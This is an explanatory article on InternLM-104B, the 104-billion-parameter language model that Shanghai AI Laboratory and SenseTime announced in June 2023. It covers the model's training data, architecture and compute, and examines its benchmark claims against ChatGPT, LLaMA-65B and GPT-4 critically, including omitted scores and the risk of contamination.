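# InternLM-104B: the June 2023 announcement and technical report

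## What was announced on 7 June 2023, and by whom

Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese technology company SenseTime announced InternLM-104B on 7 June 2023, together with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. It has 104 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. The developers trained it on 1.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They reported that it matched OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, on one large set of exam questions and beat it on three others. They called the model InternLM but later used that name for a whole series, so the suffix "104B" distinguishes the first model from the rest.

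### A report and a web page

The announcement took the form of a technical report, *InternLM: A Multilingual Language Model with Progressively Enhanced Capabilities* (2023). The InternLM Team, which named no individual authors, posted it as an 18-page PDF on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The last three pages contain samples of the model's output, and a link leads to more on the project's website. In a footnote on the first page, the team discloses that the model helped to write the report, including most of the tables in the sections on training data and evaluation. The team does not explain how the model helped, which matters a little because the tables of results are the substance of the announcement.

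The team published the PDF alongside a README, the page that visitors to a GitHub project see first. Its text survives in Ecosyste.ms' *InternLM*, an entry in an index of open-source projects. In the README, the team repeats the abstract, describes the four exam benchmarks (MMLU, AGIEval, C-Eval and GAOKAO-Bench), and shows charts of the scores and a screenshot of C-Eval's public leaderboard as it stood on 1 June. The citation the team asks readers to use gives GitHub as the place of publication, with no journal or conference.

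The release date of 7 June 2023 is secure. Liu (2024), in *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM*, an article for the business news service Yicai, dates the release to 7 June. Ecosyste.ms' *InternLM* (2024), an index entry from November 2024, puts the last change to the GitHub project at 04:52 UTC on 7 June 2023 (12:52 in Shanghai). It seems that the developers had not updated the page by November 2024, although they had promised there to share new test results as their work continued.

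The developers did not release the model. Their GitHub page offered no weights (the trained parameters needed to run it) and no training code. Ecosyste.ms lists no programming language for the project, which consisted of a PDF and a README. The Decoder reported at the time, in *With "InternLM", China enters the race for large language models*, that the team had published only technical documentation. The report and README also offered no chatbot, programming interface or waiting list.

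In June, outsiders had little besides the developers' own scores and samples by which to judge the model. It reached users later, through a SenseTime product. SenseTime (2023) wrote in its half-year results that in early July it had launched the second version of its chatbot, SenseChat, based on InternLM-104B. The public could register for SenseChat from 31 August, after the authorities had approved it, according to Ma (2023), in *SenseTime's large language model service open for registration*.

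### The developers and the "Intern" name

The team credits Shanghai AI Laboratory and SenseTime with "equal contribution" in the README and names the three universities as collaborators. The laboratory is a state-backed research institute that The Decoder calls China's national AI lab. SenseTime became known for facial recognition. The US government put the company on an export blacklist in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and in 2021 barred Americans from investing in it. SenseTime has rejected the accusations.

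By 2023 SenseTime badly needed a new line of business. It reported a loss of 3.14 billion yuan on revenue of 1.43 billion for the first half of the year, while its revenue from generative AI grew by 670 percent. It also had about 30,000 GPUs, the processors on which developers train language models, and was using around 10,000 of them for such models. SenseTime told investors that it had released InternLM-104B "in collaboration with a number of top domestic research institutions", which gave it a larger share of the credit than it had on GitHub.

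SenseTime had already presented a language model of that size on 10 April 2023, when it launched the SenseNova family of models at its computing centre in the Lingang district of Shanghai. Xinmin Evening News' *商汤推出“日日新”大模型* (2023) covered the event as the company's entry into that spring's AI contest. In a live demonstration, chief executive Xu Li had the chatbot SenseChat tell stories, write code and give medical advice. Co-founder Wang Xiaogang said the chatbot had more than 100 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI firm SenseTime releases ChatGPT challenger that gives medical advice* (2023). Only government and corporate clients could use it. SenseTime's half-year results list the April chatbot and InternLM-104B as separate achievements and do not explain how much InternLM-104B drew on the chatbot.

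The prefix "Intern" predates InternLM. SenseTime, Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities first gave it to a general vision model, a network for interpreting images, which Jing Shao and colleagues described in a November 2021 paper. As more models followed, including InternImage and InternVideo, the partners redefined "Intern" as the name of a series. On 14 March 2023 SenseTime unveiled Intern 2.5, an open-source model for images and text with 3 billion parameters. Ma (2023), in *SenseTime unveils open-source AI model amid ChatGPT boom*, names Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua University among the model's developers.

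In Chinese, the series is called Shusheng (书生, "scholar") and the language model is called Shusheng Puyu. Xinmin (2023) used that name when it reported the model's formal debut in June and an upgrade a month later. The laboratory still uses the English prefix "Intern". In February 2026 it open-sourced Intern-S1-Pro, a science model with a trillion parameters (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model*, 2026).

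### Parameters, pretraining and few-shot tests

A language model works on tokens, the units into which software cuts a text, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, the long first stage, developers feed the model real text, compare its predictions with the token that actually follows, and adjust the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The InternLM team did this over 1.6 trillion tokens. Everything the model can do comes from these small adjustments, since nobody writes grammar or facts into the parameters by hand. Developers usually then train the model on instructions and good answers, as the InternLM team did, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it.

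Stored in a common format that uses two bytes each, 104 billion parameters take up about 208 gigabytes. No single GPU in 2023 had that much memory, but a university or company with several GPUs could run a model of this size if it had the file of parameters. A model has open weights when its developers let anyone download that file.

Researchers test a finished model by asking it questions and counting the right answers. In few-shot testing, the prompt gives the model a few solved questions before the one it must answer; in zero-shot testing, it gives none. The solved questions show the model what kind of answer the tester wants but do not change its parameters. The InternLM Team used five solved examples for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and none for AGIEval, which draws on Chinese and American exams. Such choices can change a score, so a comparison between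 two models is fair only if testers present the task to both in the same way.

### The four models of comparison

The models that the team compared with InternLM-104B on the exams included OpenAI's ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023 (Dong, 2023, *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*). In comparisons from mid-2023, "ChatGPT" usually means the version that ran on GPT-3.5. TechNode reported that it had 175 billion parameters, but that is the published size of the older GPT-3, and OpenAI had not released a figure for ChatGPT. GPT-4 was stronger than ChatGPT by a wide margin, and the InternLM authors call it the most advanced language model so far. OpenAI did not release the weights of either model.

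The other two were models that outside researchers could run. Meta released LLaMA-65B, with 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. The InternLM technical report calls it open-source, somewhat loosely, since Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Copies leaked onto the internet soon afterwards, and a great deal of academic work was quickly built on the model. Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI released GLM-130B, with 130 billion parameters, in August 2022. They built it for both English and Chinese, and other researchers often used it as a baseline in tests of Chinese.

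Neither LLaMA-65B nor GLM-130B was hard to beat on Chinese exams. Meta had trained LLaMA-65B overwhelmingly on English, and GLM-130B predated ChatGPT. The Chinese chatbots released in spring 2023 would have been a closer comparison, but the technical report's tables include none of them.

Several Chinese organisations had already presented large language models that spring. Baidu presented ERNIE Bot in March, Alibaba presented Tongyi Qianwen in April, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek presented Spark in May. The Tsinghua group behind GLM-130B had also released ChatGLM-6B, a small chat model with open weights. By 3 July, Chinese companies, universities and institutes had produced dozens of large models, according to Xinmin Evening News' *百模大战”抢滩智慧未来* (2023), which described a "war of a hundred models". A claim to have surpassed ChatGPT had commercial value in such a crowded field,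 and SenseTime used it in August, when it told investors that InternLM-104B had been the first Chinese base model to do so.

### The stated motive and the missing weights

The reason the developers gave concerned OpenAI and Google rather than Chinese competitors. In the introduction to the technical report, they complain that leading institutions such as these were "becoming increasingly conservative when it comes to technological sharing" and disclosed few details of their models and plans. In their view, the models that other groups had published, GLM-130B, LLaMA and BLOOM (the work of an international group of researchers), could hold an interesting conversation but fell well short of OpenAI's models in complex reasoning, reading comprehension and work across languages. Their stated aim was to build a multilingual model that could compete on such tasks.

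The complaint had a basis. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware and the make-up of the training data. But the InternLM team withheld the weights of InternLM-104B, which were what had made LLaMA-65B and GLM-130B useful to other researchers.

The team disclosed more than OpenAI had for GPT-4, but less than Meta. It gave the number and width of the model's layers, a breakdown of the training data and many of the training settings, all of which OpenAI had withheld. But the data breakdown has only six categories, and one of them, "massive web text", accounts for three quarters of the tokens. That isn't enough detail to rebuild the model, and outsiders couldn't rerun the tests without the weights.

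The technical report promises a competitive model but commits to sharing only further test results, not the model itself. Readers might reasonably have expected a download link, since the report complains about secrecy and the same partners had opened Intern 2.5 three months earlier. The report doesn't explain why InternLM-104B was treated differently. The most obvious explanation is commercial value, since SenseTime built a product on the model within weeks, but this is a guess. By late August, according to SenseTime, the partners had released the weights of a much smaller relative, InternLM-7B, free of charge, including for commercial use.

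### The first day of the Gaokao

The announcement was made on the first day of the 2023 Gaokao, China's national college entrance examination. Zhang and Gao (2023) reported that candidates in Qingdao left the Chinese exam that morning in good spirits. In Shanghai, the essay question, on why people explore the unfamiliar, was widely debated as soon as it was released at midday, according to Wang (2023). The InternLM team made its last change to the GitHub page at around the same time.

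The team's tests also draw heavily on the exam. Gaokao questions make up all of GAOKAO-Bench and nine of the 19 task sets that the technical report counts in AGIEval. In the report and the README, the developers mention the Gaokao only as a source of test questions. They don't use the exam-day launch for publicity in either document, though it would have been easy to do so, and the matching dates may be a coincidence.

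## How the model was trained, according to the technical report

Nearly everything outsiders know about how InternLM-104B was trained comes from about two and a half pages of the technical report, *InternLM*. The report describes three stages: data preparation, pretraining, and alignment (further training on instructions and human preferences). Readers can calculate some of the missing details and find a few more in the laboratory's later papers.

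### The training data

The team pretrained the model on 1,604.9 billion tokens, a subset of a larger collection whose size it does not give.

| Source | Share | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 75.1% | 1,205.3 |
| Code | 7.6% | 122.2 |
| Encyclopedias | 4.9% | 78.2 |
| Other | 4.6% | 73.8 |
| Books | 4.5% | 72.7 |
| Academic papers | 3.3% | 52.7 |

The team does not name the websites, archives or book collections that the text in any of these rows came from. It also does not explain the "other" category, which contains slightly more text than all the books.

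The team used byte-pair encoding to build a vocabulary of about 65,500 tokens. The method starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly adds the most frequent adjacent pair in the corpus as a new token until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. LLaMA-65B has a different vocabulary, so its tokens do not represent quite the same amount of text as InternLM-104B's.

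The team cleaned the training data in four steps. It first used software to sort documents by language, then applied rules to remove irrelevant or poor text. Next, it used a small language model, which it had trained on a "gold-standard" corpus, to pick out the good documents. Finally, it removed near-identical documents and exact duplicate paragraphs, because it had found that repetition hurt the model.

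These were standard steps by mid-2023. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2023), researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, describe similar ones in a Chinese-language review, *基座模型训练中的数据与模型架构*. They say the work is harder in Chinese because most cleaning software supported only English, and because Chinese web pages often have advertisements in the middle of sentences. They cite mixed evidence on duplicates. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that a training set with 10 percent repeated data could make a model perform like one half its size, but Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four repetitions did almost no harm.

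The review also includes a step for deleting personal information, which the InternLM team does not mention. The team does not describe searching its training data for test questions either. This second omission matters more for the scores, because published exam questions circulate on the web and a model trained on them can answer from memory. Researchers call this problem contamination.

The InternLM team also doesn't give the split between languages, although it calls the model multilingual in the report's title. It says only that it concentrated on English and Chinese and that other languages made up a small percentage. Yan and colleagues estimated that developers could obtain less than a trillion tokens of Chinese text, and their itemised count of novels, news, court judgments and other sources came to 599 billion. By these rough estimates, Chinese made up at most about 60 percent of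 the corpus, or 37 percent on the itemised count, unless the team repeated text.

The developers did publish the language split for a successor model. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists text that is about 73 percent English and 27 percent Chinese by file size. The 2023 mix may have been quite different.

### The size and shape of the network

InternLM-104B is a decoder-only transformer, the same general design as OpenAI's GPT models. The network represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through 82 layers. In each layer, 80 attention heads mix in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's numbers separately. Each head handles 128 numbers, so the model's width, meaning the length of each token's list, is 80 × 128 = 10,240.

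These figures account for the 104 billion parameters. Attention normally uses four square matrices of the model's width, or 4 × 10,240² parameters per layer. A feed-forward network of the usual kind, four times as wide inside as outside, adds 8 × 10,240². All the layers together then have

12 × 82 × 10,240² ≈ 103.2 billion parameters.

The table that turns vocabulary entries into lists of numbers adds 65,500 × 10,240, or about 0.7 billion, parameters, which brings the total to 103.9 billion. The team does not state the feed-forward width, but this total is so close to 104 billion that the assumed width is probably right. The team also does not say how the model represents word order or which kind of normalisation it uses to keep the numbers in a stable range. Yan and colleagues tabulate both for most of a dozen other models.

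The model could process about 2,000 tokens at a time, compared with 32,000 for GPT-4. The team blames this limit for the model's weaknesses in long articles, long conversations, complex reasoning and mathematics. The explanation works for long articles but is less convincing for mathematics, since a school problem and its solution fit easily into 2,000 tokens.

### Training in phases

The team calls its method "multi-phase progressive pretraining". Instead of fixing the data mix and settings once for all 1.6 trillion tokens, it split the run into phases. Each went roughly like this:

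1. The team picked a capability to improve and set the proportions of the data to suit, drawing on earlier phases and side experiments.
2. It chose test sets that would measure progress towards that goal.
3. It set the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and trained the model on text that it had not already used.
4. It checked the results. If they fell short, the team could resume from the end of that phase and did not have to start the whole run again.

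The learning rate determines how far each step moves the parameters. In every phase it rose to a peak over the first 2.5 percent of the steps and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. The peaks ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁴ down to 4 × 10⁻⁵, but the team does not say which peak each phase used.

A run of this length takes months, so it helps to be able to adjust the training partway. Resuming from the end of a disappointing phase keeps that phase's effects on the parameters, while restarting from its beginning removes them but wastes the phase's computation. The team does not discuss this trade-off.

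Using test results to guide training has risks. Yan and colleagues give the example of a model whose score fell from 66.5 to 64.7 between 20 billion and 100 billion tokens of training with one prompt wording, but rose from 71.6 to 77.1 with another. If developers choose their data mix by monitoring particular tests, the final scores on those tests will also somewhat overstate the model's ability. The InternLM team does not name the tests it monitored, so readers cannot tell whether those tests included the exams in its headline results.

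The team does not give the number of phases, their lengths, their goals or their data mixes. It also reports no comparison run without the phases. Nothing in the report shows that the method produced a better model than an ordinary single run, though it may well have helped. For InternLM2, Cai and colleagues do name three phases: training on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, then on longer ones, then on material for specific capabilities.

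### Uniscale-LLM, the training system

Training a model takes far more memory than running it because, along with the parameters, the system must hold a proposed correction for each one (the gradients) and the running averages that the optimiser uses to smooth those corrections. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, SenseTime and several universities, gives the usual total as 16 bytes per parameter. For 104 billion parameters that is about 1,660 gigabytes, or the entire memory of 21 of the laboratory's 80-gigabyte GPUs, not counting the memory needed for the calculations.

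The team built a system called Uniscale-LLM to spread this load. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer across several GPUs, which each do part of the same multiplication. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different groups of GPUs and passes the data from one group to the next. Data parallelism runs several copies of the split model on different text and combines their gradients after each step. Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every copy stores the same optimiser data, so the zero redundancy optimiser (ZeRO) stores only a slice of that data on each GPU.

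The team does not say how it combined these techniques for InternLM-104B. In tests with a 123-billion-parameter model, the laboratory's researchers split each layer across 8 GPUs and the stack of layers into 4 parts, so one copy of the model occupied 32 GPUs.

Uniscale-LLM also saved a checkpoint, a full copy of the training state, in the background every hour or every few hours. After a hardware fault or a loss spike (a sudden, lasting jump in the prediction error), the team could restart from the last checkpoint. The technical report describes recovery as quick and the system as stable, and says it was stress-tested on 2,048 GPUs with models of more than 200 billion parameters.

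*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, a paper by the laboratory's researchers, describes more trouble that spring than the technical report does. It plots the pretraining of a "104B model" in March and April 2023, when engineers restarted every failed job by hand. The software was still under development, and the run lost a substantial part of its progress by returning to old checkpoints. A 123-billion-parameter model ran more steadily a month later, after the engineers had begun saving checkpoints more often and found a way to stop a job without losing its latest results. The paper does not call the smaller model InternLM, but the size, date and laboratory all match, so it is probably the same model. If so, the quick recovery described in the technical report fits the system in June better than the run that produced the model.

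### How much computing it took

The team does not say which type of GPU it used or how long training took. It reports a speed of 203.6 tokens per GPU per second on 1,024 GPUs, and the estimates here use that speed and the published sizes. At 203.6 × 1,024 ≈ 208,500 tokens per second, 1.6 trillion tokens take about 7.7 million seconds, or 89 days, not counting time lost to failures. The team says speed increases almost linearly with the number of GPUs up to 2,048, so using 2,048 would cut the time to about 45 days. Since the README shows a leaderboard from 1 June, a run on 1,024 GPUs must have started by early March.

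The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For InternLM-104B, that gives 6 × 104 billion × 1.6 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations. The table compares this total with those for the two open models in the team's tests, using the token counts Yan and colleagues list for them.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations (derived) |
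|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-104B | 104 billion | 1.6 trillion | 15 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 0.45 trillion | 3.5 | 3.5 × 10²³ |

InternLM-104B was therefore trained with nearly twice as much compute as LLaMA-65B and almost three times as much as GLM-130B, which would partly explain a better score than either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates in its table *Compute-intensive models* that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about twenty times as many as InternLM-104B, though it calls this estimate rough.

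The run was still large for 2023. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 42 models from that year trained with more than 10²³ operations. Of the models above that threshold with downloadable weights, 86 percent used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, so InternLM-104B would have ranked near the top of the open models by training compute if the team had released it.

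The team very likely used Nvidia A100 GPUs. At the reported speed, each GPU did about 127 trillion useful operations per second, which is 41 percent of the A100's peak speed. Epoch AI assumes a similar 40 percent for Meta's Llama 2. The laboratory also had 4,704 A100s in its two language-model clusters in 2023.

For its choice of model size, the team cites a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that developers with a fixed computing budget should increase parameters and data in proportion. Practitioners usually summarise this as about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 104 billion parameters needs 2.1 trillion tokens, and the team used about a quarter less. For the same amount of computing, the rule gives about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens, which is close to what the team used.

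### Alignment

After pretraining, the team followed the procedure that OpenAI had published for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model kept learning to predict text, now from about 5 million prompts and responses. These included single questions and longer conversations. For variety, the team added examples made with self-instruct, a technique in which a language model writes new instructions and answers from a few samples.

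Next the team trained a reward model, a second network that scores responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. For its training data, the team took prompts from users' online conversations and also wrote toxic prompts. It then collected responses from human annotators and language models, and recorded which were preferable. The reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with a new last layer.

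The final step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how much each update changes the model. This takes a lot of computing power for a model this large. For InternLM2, Cai and colleagues ran four models of equal size at once and trained two of them.

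The team says RLHF "can help reduce the toxicity of the outputs" but gives no figure for toxicity before or after. The safety tests in *InternLM* measure truthfulness and stereotypes instead. The team also doesn't say how many preference judgements it collected, what languages they were in, or which model wrote the self-instruct examples. Other developers had used OpenAI's models to write such examples. If the InternLM team did the same, InternLM-104B was trained partly on the output of models from OpenAI, whose chatbot it was meant to outperform.

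The team also does not say whether the 5 million examples included exam questions, which would help prepare the model for multiple-choice tests, or whether the version tested on each exam had gone through RLHF. It says only that, for tests requiring written answers, it had fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions.

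## Reported results against ChatGPT, LLaMA and GPT-4

The claim that InternLM-104B had surpassed ChatGPT rests mainly on four benchmarks built from human exams. In *InternLM*, the team gives these scores, as percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | InternLM-104B | ChatGPT | LLaMA-65B | GLM-130B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.2 | 67.3 | 63.5 | 44.8 | 86.4 |
| AGIEval | 49.2 | 42.9 | 34.0 | 34.2 | 56.4 |
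| C-Eval | 62.7 | 54.4 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 68.7 |
| GAOKAO-Bench | 65.6 | 51.3 | 19.0 | 22.4 | not given |

MMLU has about 15,000 questions, all in English, on subjects from school mathematics to law. AGIEval, from Microsoft, has 8,062 questions from exams including the Gaokao, the SAT and law school admission tests. C-Eval has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects, at levels from middle school to professional. GAOKAO-Bench has 2,811 questions from the Gaokao papers of 2010 to 2022.

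InternLM-104B tied with ChatGPT on MMLU, the only one of the four benchmarks without Chinese exams, and led by 6.3, 8.3 and 14.3 points on the other three. The team also reports these leads as relative gains of 14.7, 15.2 and 27.9 percent. GPT-4 scored higher than InternLM-104B on every benchmark for which the team lists a GPT-4 result, by 6 points on C-Eval and 19 on MMLU.

The tie with ChatGPT on MMLU depends on using 67.3 as ChatGPT's score. That figure matches one that Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023) obtained with their own test scripts in *Chain-of-Thought Hub*. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists GPT-3.5 at 70.0, which would put InternLM-104B almost three points behind. By subject, InternLM-104B did better than ChatGPT in the humanities and social sciences and worse in science and mathematics.

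The lead over LLaMA-65B on MMLU isn't secure either. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) reports that a brief round of training on instructions raised the model's score from 63.4 to 68.9, which is higher than the scores the InternLM team lists for InternLM-104B and ChatGPT.

### AGIEval row by row

The AGIEval average covers 21 rows of results, one of which repeats the SAT English questions without their reading passages. InternLM-104B beat ChatGPT in 15 rows, but most of its lead came from the Gaokao.

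| Rows | InternLM-104B | ChatGPT | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Gaokao sets | 57.3 | 45.8 | 11.5 |
| Twelve other sets | 43.1 | 40.7 | 2.4 |
| All 21 | 49.2 | 42.9 | 6.3 |

Every row counts equally in the average, so the Gaokao accounts for about 78 percent of the total lead. The largest gaps were in Chinese (69.5 against 39.0), biology (76.2 against 52.9) and history (81.7 against 59.7). Outside the Gaokao, InternLM-104B did well on English verbal reasoning, scoring 66.9 on the logical reasoning part of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, against 52.6 for ChatGPT.

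ChatGPT won six rows, including all five in mathematics:

| Row | InternLM-104B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 4.5 | 26.4 |
| Gaokao mathematics, fill-in | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| Gaokao mathematics, multiple choice | 29.6 | 36.5 |
| Algebra word problems | 27.2 | 31.9 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 20.4 | 24.4 |
| SAT mathematics | 40.9 | 42.7 |

LSAT questions have five options, so a score of 20.4 is about what random guessing would give. MATH alone accounts for much of InternLM-104B's weak results outside the Gaokao. Excluding it raises the model's average lead from 2.4 points to 4.6 across the remaining eleven sets.

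The ChatGPT and GPT-4 scores come from *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), which tested each model with and without solved examples, and with and without chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The InternLM team used the results with neither aid. With chain of thought and no examples, ChatGPT's score rose from 42.7 to 70.9 on SAT mathematics and from 31.9 to 55.9 on the algebra problems, but fell on many other sets. ChatGPT's best average in any of the four settings was 45.0, still below InternLM-104B's 49.2.

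Zhong and colleagues warn that the chat interface they used for ChatGPT can produce reasoning steps even without a request for them. If ChatGPT worked through the MATH problems while InternLM-104B gave only answers, the 22-point gap between them partly reflects that difference. With four solved examples and chain of thought, InternLM-104B scored 14.9 on MATH. In a similar setting, ChatGPT scored 30.1 on a sample of 1,000 problems, still about twice as high.

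InternLM-104B beat GPT-4 in seven rows, six of them from the Gaokao. Its margin was 16 points in Chinese but only half a point in biology and chemistry. It also exceeded Zhong and colleagues' estimate of the average human candidate's score in eight rows, five of them Gaokao subjects, but its overall average of 49.2 was well below the human average of 67.

### C-Eval and GAOKAO-Bench

The InternLM team gives conflicting accounts of how it ran C-Eval. Its table of settings lists five solved examples, but its discussion of the results describes a zero-shot test. Huang, Bai and colleagues published both kinds of score for other models in *C-EVAL*, and the InternLM team used the five-shot ones. ChatGPT scored 54.4 with five examples and 51.0 with none, so InternLM-104B led by 8.3 points if its own test was five-shot and 11.7 if it was zero-shot. C-Eval's test set has more than 12,000 questions,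 so chance can't plausibly explain either lead.

The number of examples in the prompt matters more for GLM-130B, which scored 44.0 with none and 40.3 with five. The InternLM team's table uses the five-example score, which makes GLM-130B look somewhat weaker than it was. According to the C-Eval project page, many models trained on instructions do better without examples.

InternLM-104B's score of 65.6 on GAOKAO-Bench covers only the multiple-choice questions, not the whole exam. The benchmark has 1,781 objective questions, which software can mark, and 1,030 that need a human marker. For *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) had teachers mark the written answers of several other models. ChatGPT scored 53.2 on the objective questions and 35.8 on the written ones, while GPT-4 scored 72.2 and 51.9. InternLM-104B would probably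 also have scored lower on the written questions.

Zhang and colleagues' objective scores also allow two comparisons missing from *InternLM*. InternLM-104B's 65.6 is below GPT-4's 72.2 but above the 56.6 scored by a Chinese competitor, Baidu's ERNIE Bot. The two teams may have weighted the questions differently, so these gaps are approximate, but they suggest that InternLM-104B was a strong model by Chinese standards that summer.

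InternLM-104B's large lead over LLaMA-65B on this benchmark is less informative, because some of it may reflect InternLM-104B's ability to follow the required answer format. Zhang and colleagues' prompts specify that format, and the scoring software gives no credit for an answer it can't find. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. LLaMA-65B scored 19.0, and GLM-130B was also below 25.

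The English results also suggest how much the test set-up matters. The InternLM team reports that ChatGPT was better at English reading comprehension on GAOKAO-Bench, but InternLM-104B beat ChatGPT by 93.1 to 84.9 on AGIEval's Gaokao English set. Both benchmarks draw on the same national exam.

### The other tests and the missing ChatGPT scores

Beyond the exams, the team compared InternLM-104B mostly with LLaMA-65B, and InternLM-104B scored higher on every test in this table. The last column adds ChatGPT scores, all but one from other papers.

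| Test | InternLM-104B | LLaMA-65B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.9 | 50.9 | 74.9 (Fu and colleagues) |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 14.9 | 10.9 | 30.1 (Zhong and colleagues) |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 28.1 | 23.7 | 48.1 (OpenAI) |
| MBPP (Python programming) | 41.4 | 37.7 | – |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 69.8 | 68.2 | – |
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 27.6 | 23.8 | – |
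| RACE-high (English reading) | 88.9 | 51.6 | 81.2 (*InternLM*) |

Some of InternLM-104B's leads over LLaMA-65B were small. Its 4.4-point lead on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, amounts to about seven more problems solved. Such modest gains are roughly what one would expect, since InternLM-104B had nearly twice as much training compute. Its lead in translation was much larger, with an average score of 33.9 against LLaMA-65B's 15.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

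The 37-point gap on RACE-high needs a different explanation. Meta's researchers tested LLaMA-65B by calculating which answer was the most probable continuation of the text, which can give much lower scores than showing a model the options and asking it to choose. The InternLM team says it followed their set-up, but doesn't say whether its fine-tuning data included RACE's large public set of training questions.

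The team says it took ChatGPT's and GPT-4's scores from published papers and could not compare the models where no score was public. But ChatGPT's scores on GSM8K and HumanEval were public. Fu and colleagues had reported that ChatGPT scored 67.3 on MMLU, 54.4 on C-Eval, 74.9 on GSM8K and 48.1 on HumanEval. *InternLM* includes the MMLU and C-Eval scores in its main table but omits the other two. The team knew the paper by Fu and colleagues, which it cites as the model for its mathematics prompts.

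With those scores included, InternLM-104B trails ChatGPT by 12 points in school mathematics and 20 in programming. The team also trained a version for code, which scored 45.7 on HumanEval, still a little below ChatGPT. OpenAI gives GPT-3.5 a lower GSM8K score of 57.1, which would put InternLM-104B ahead. The 74.9 from Fu and colleagues is the fairer comparison, because they and the InternLM team both used chain of thought, while OpenAI lists none for its result.

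The omission may have been an oversight, but it favours InternLM-104B. The team says in the introduction that on such tests its model beats ChatGPT in some areas and loses in others. That is a fair summary of the published evidence, but only one of these tables, the one for RACE, includes ChatGPT, and InternLM-104B did better on that test.

The mathematics table has a similar gap. It includes PaLM-540B, a large Google model, but omits Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematics. *LLaMA* lists scores for both. Minerva scored 33.6 on MATH, more than twice InternLM-104B's 14.9, but slightly lower than InternLM-104B on GSM8K, where OpenAI gives Minerva's score as 58.8. ChatGPT outscored InternLM-104B on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, so the abstract's claim of state-of-the-art performance in mathematics and coding is untrue on those tests.

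*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports GSM8K scores of 88 to 94 for four recent open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. All four beat each of these earlier results except GPT-4's 92.0, which only one of them beats.

### Safety tests

The team ran two safety tests and compared the results with GPT-3 and LLaMA-65B, but not with ChatGPT. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and a second language model judges the answers. InternLM-104B answered truthfully 63 percent of the time, against 57 percent for LLaMA-65B and 28 percent for GPT-3.

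A second row, labeled "Informative", gives InternLM-104B 0.68, LLaMA-65B 0.53 and GPT-3 0.25. The team took the last two numbers from *LLaMA*, where they are the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. InternLM-104B's 0.68 can't be the same measure, because only 0.63 of its answers are truthful. It is probably the share that are informative, whether true or not. In that case, the share that are both could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.63, so InternLM-104B may have done better or worse than LLaMA-65B. This table doesn't support the team's claim to a considerable lead in informativeness.

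CrowS-Pairs measures stereotyping with pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability, so a model with no preference would score 50. InternLM-104B averaged 65.4, only slightly below LLaMA-65B (66.6) and GPT-3 (67.2). It was the least biased of the three in four of the nine categories (gender, sexual orientation, physical appearance and socioeconomic status) and the most biased on disability.

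Neither test shows whether the model would refuse a dangerous request. Meta's researchers had also measured how often LLaMA-65B produced toxic text, using about 100,000 prompts. The InternLM team published no such result.

### Contamination

Exam questions circulate widely online, often with their answers, and three quarters of InternLM-104B's training data came from the web. If an exam question was in the training data, the model may reproduce the answer from memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions. For GPT-4's exam results, OpenAI also scored each exam without the questions that appeared in the training data, and reported the lower of the two scores. The InternLM team doesn't describe checking whether exam questions appeared in its training data.

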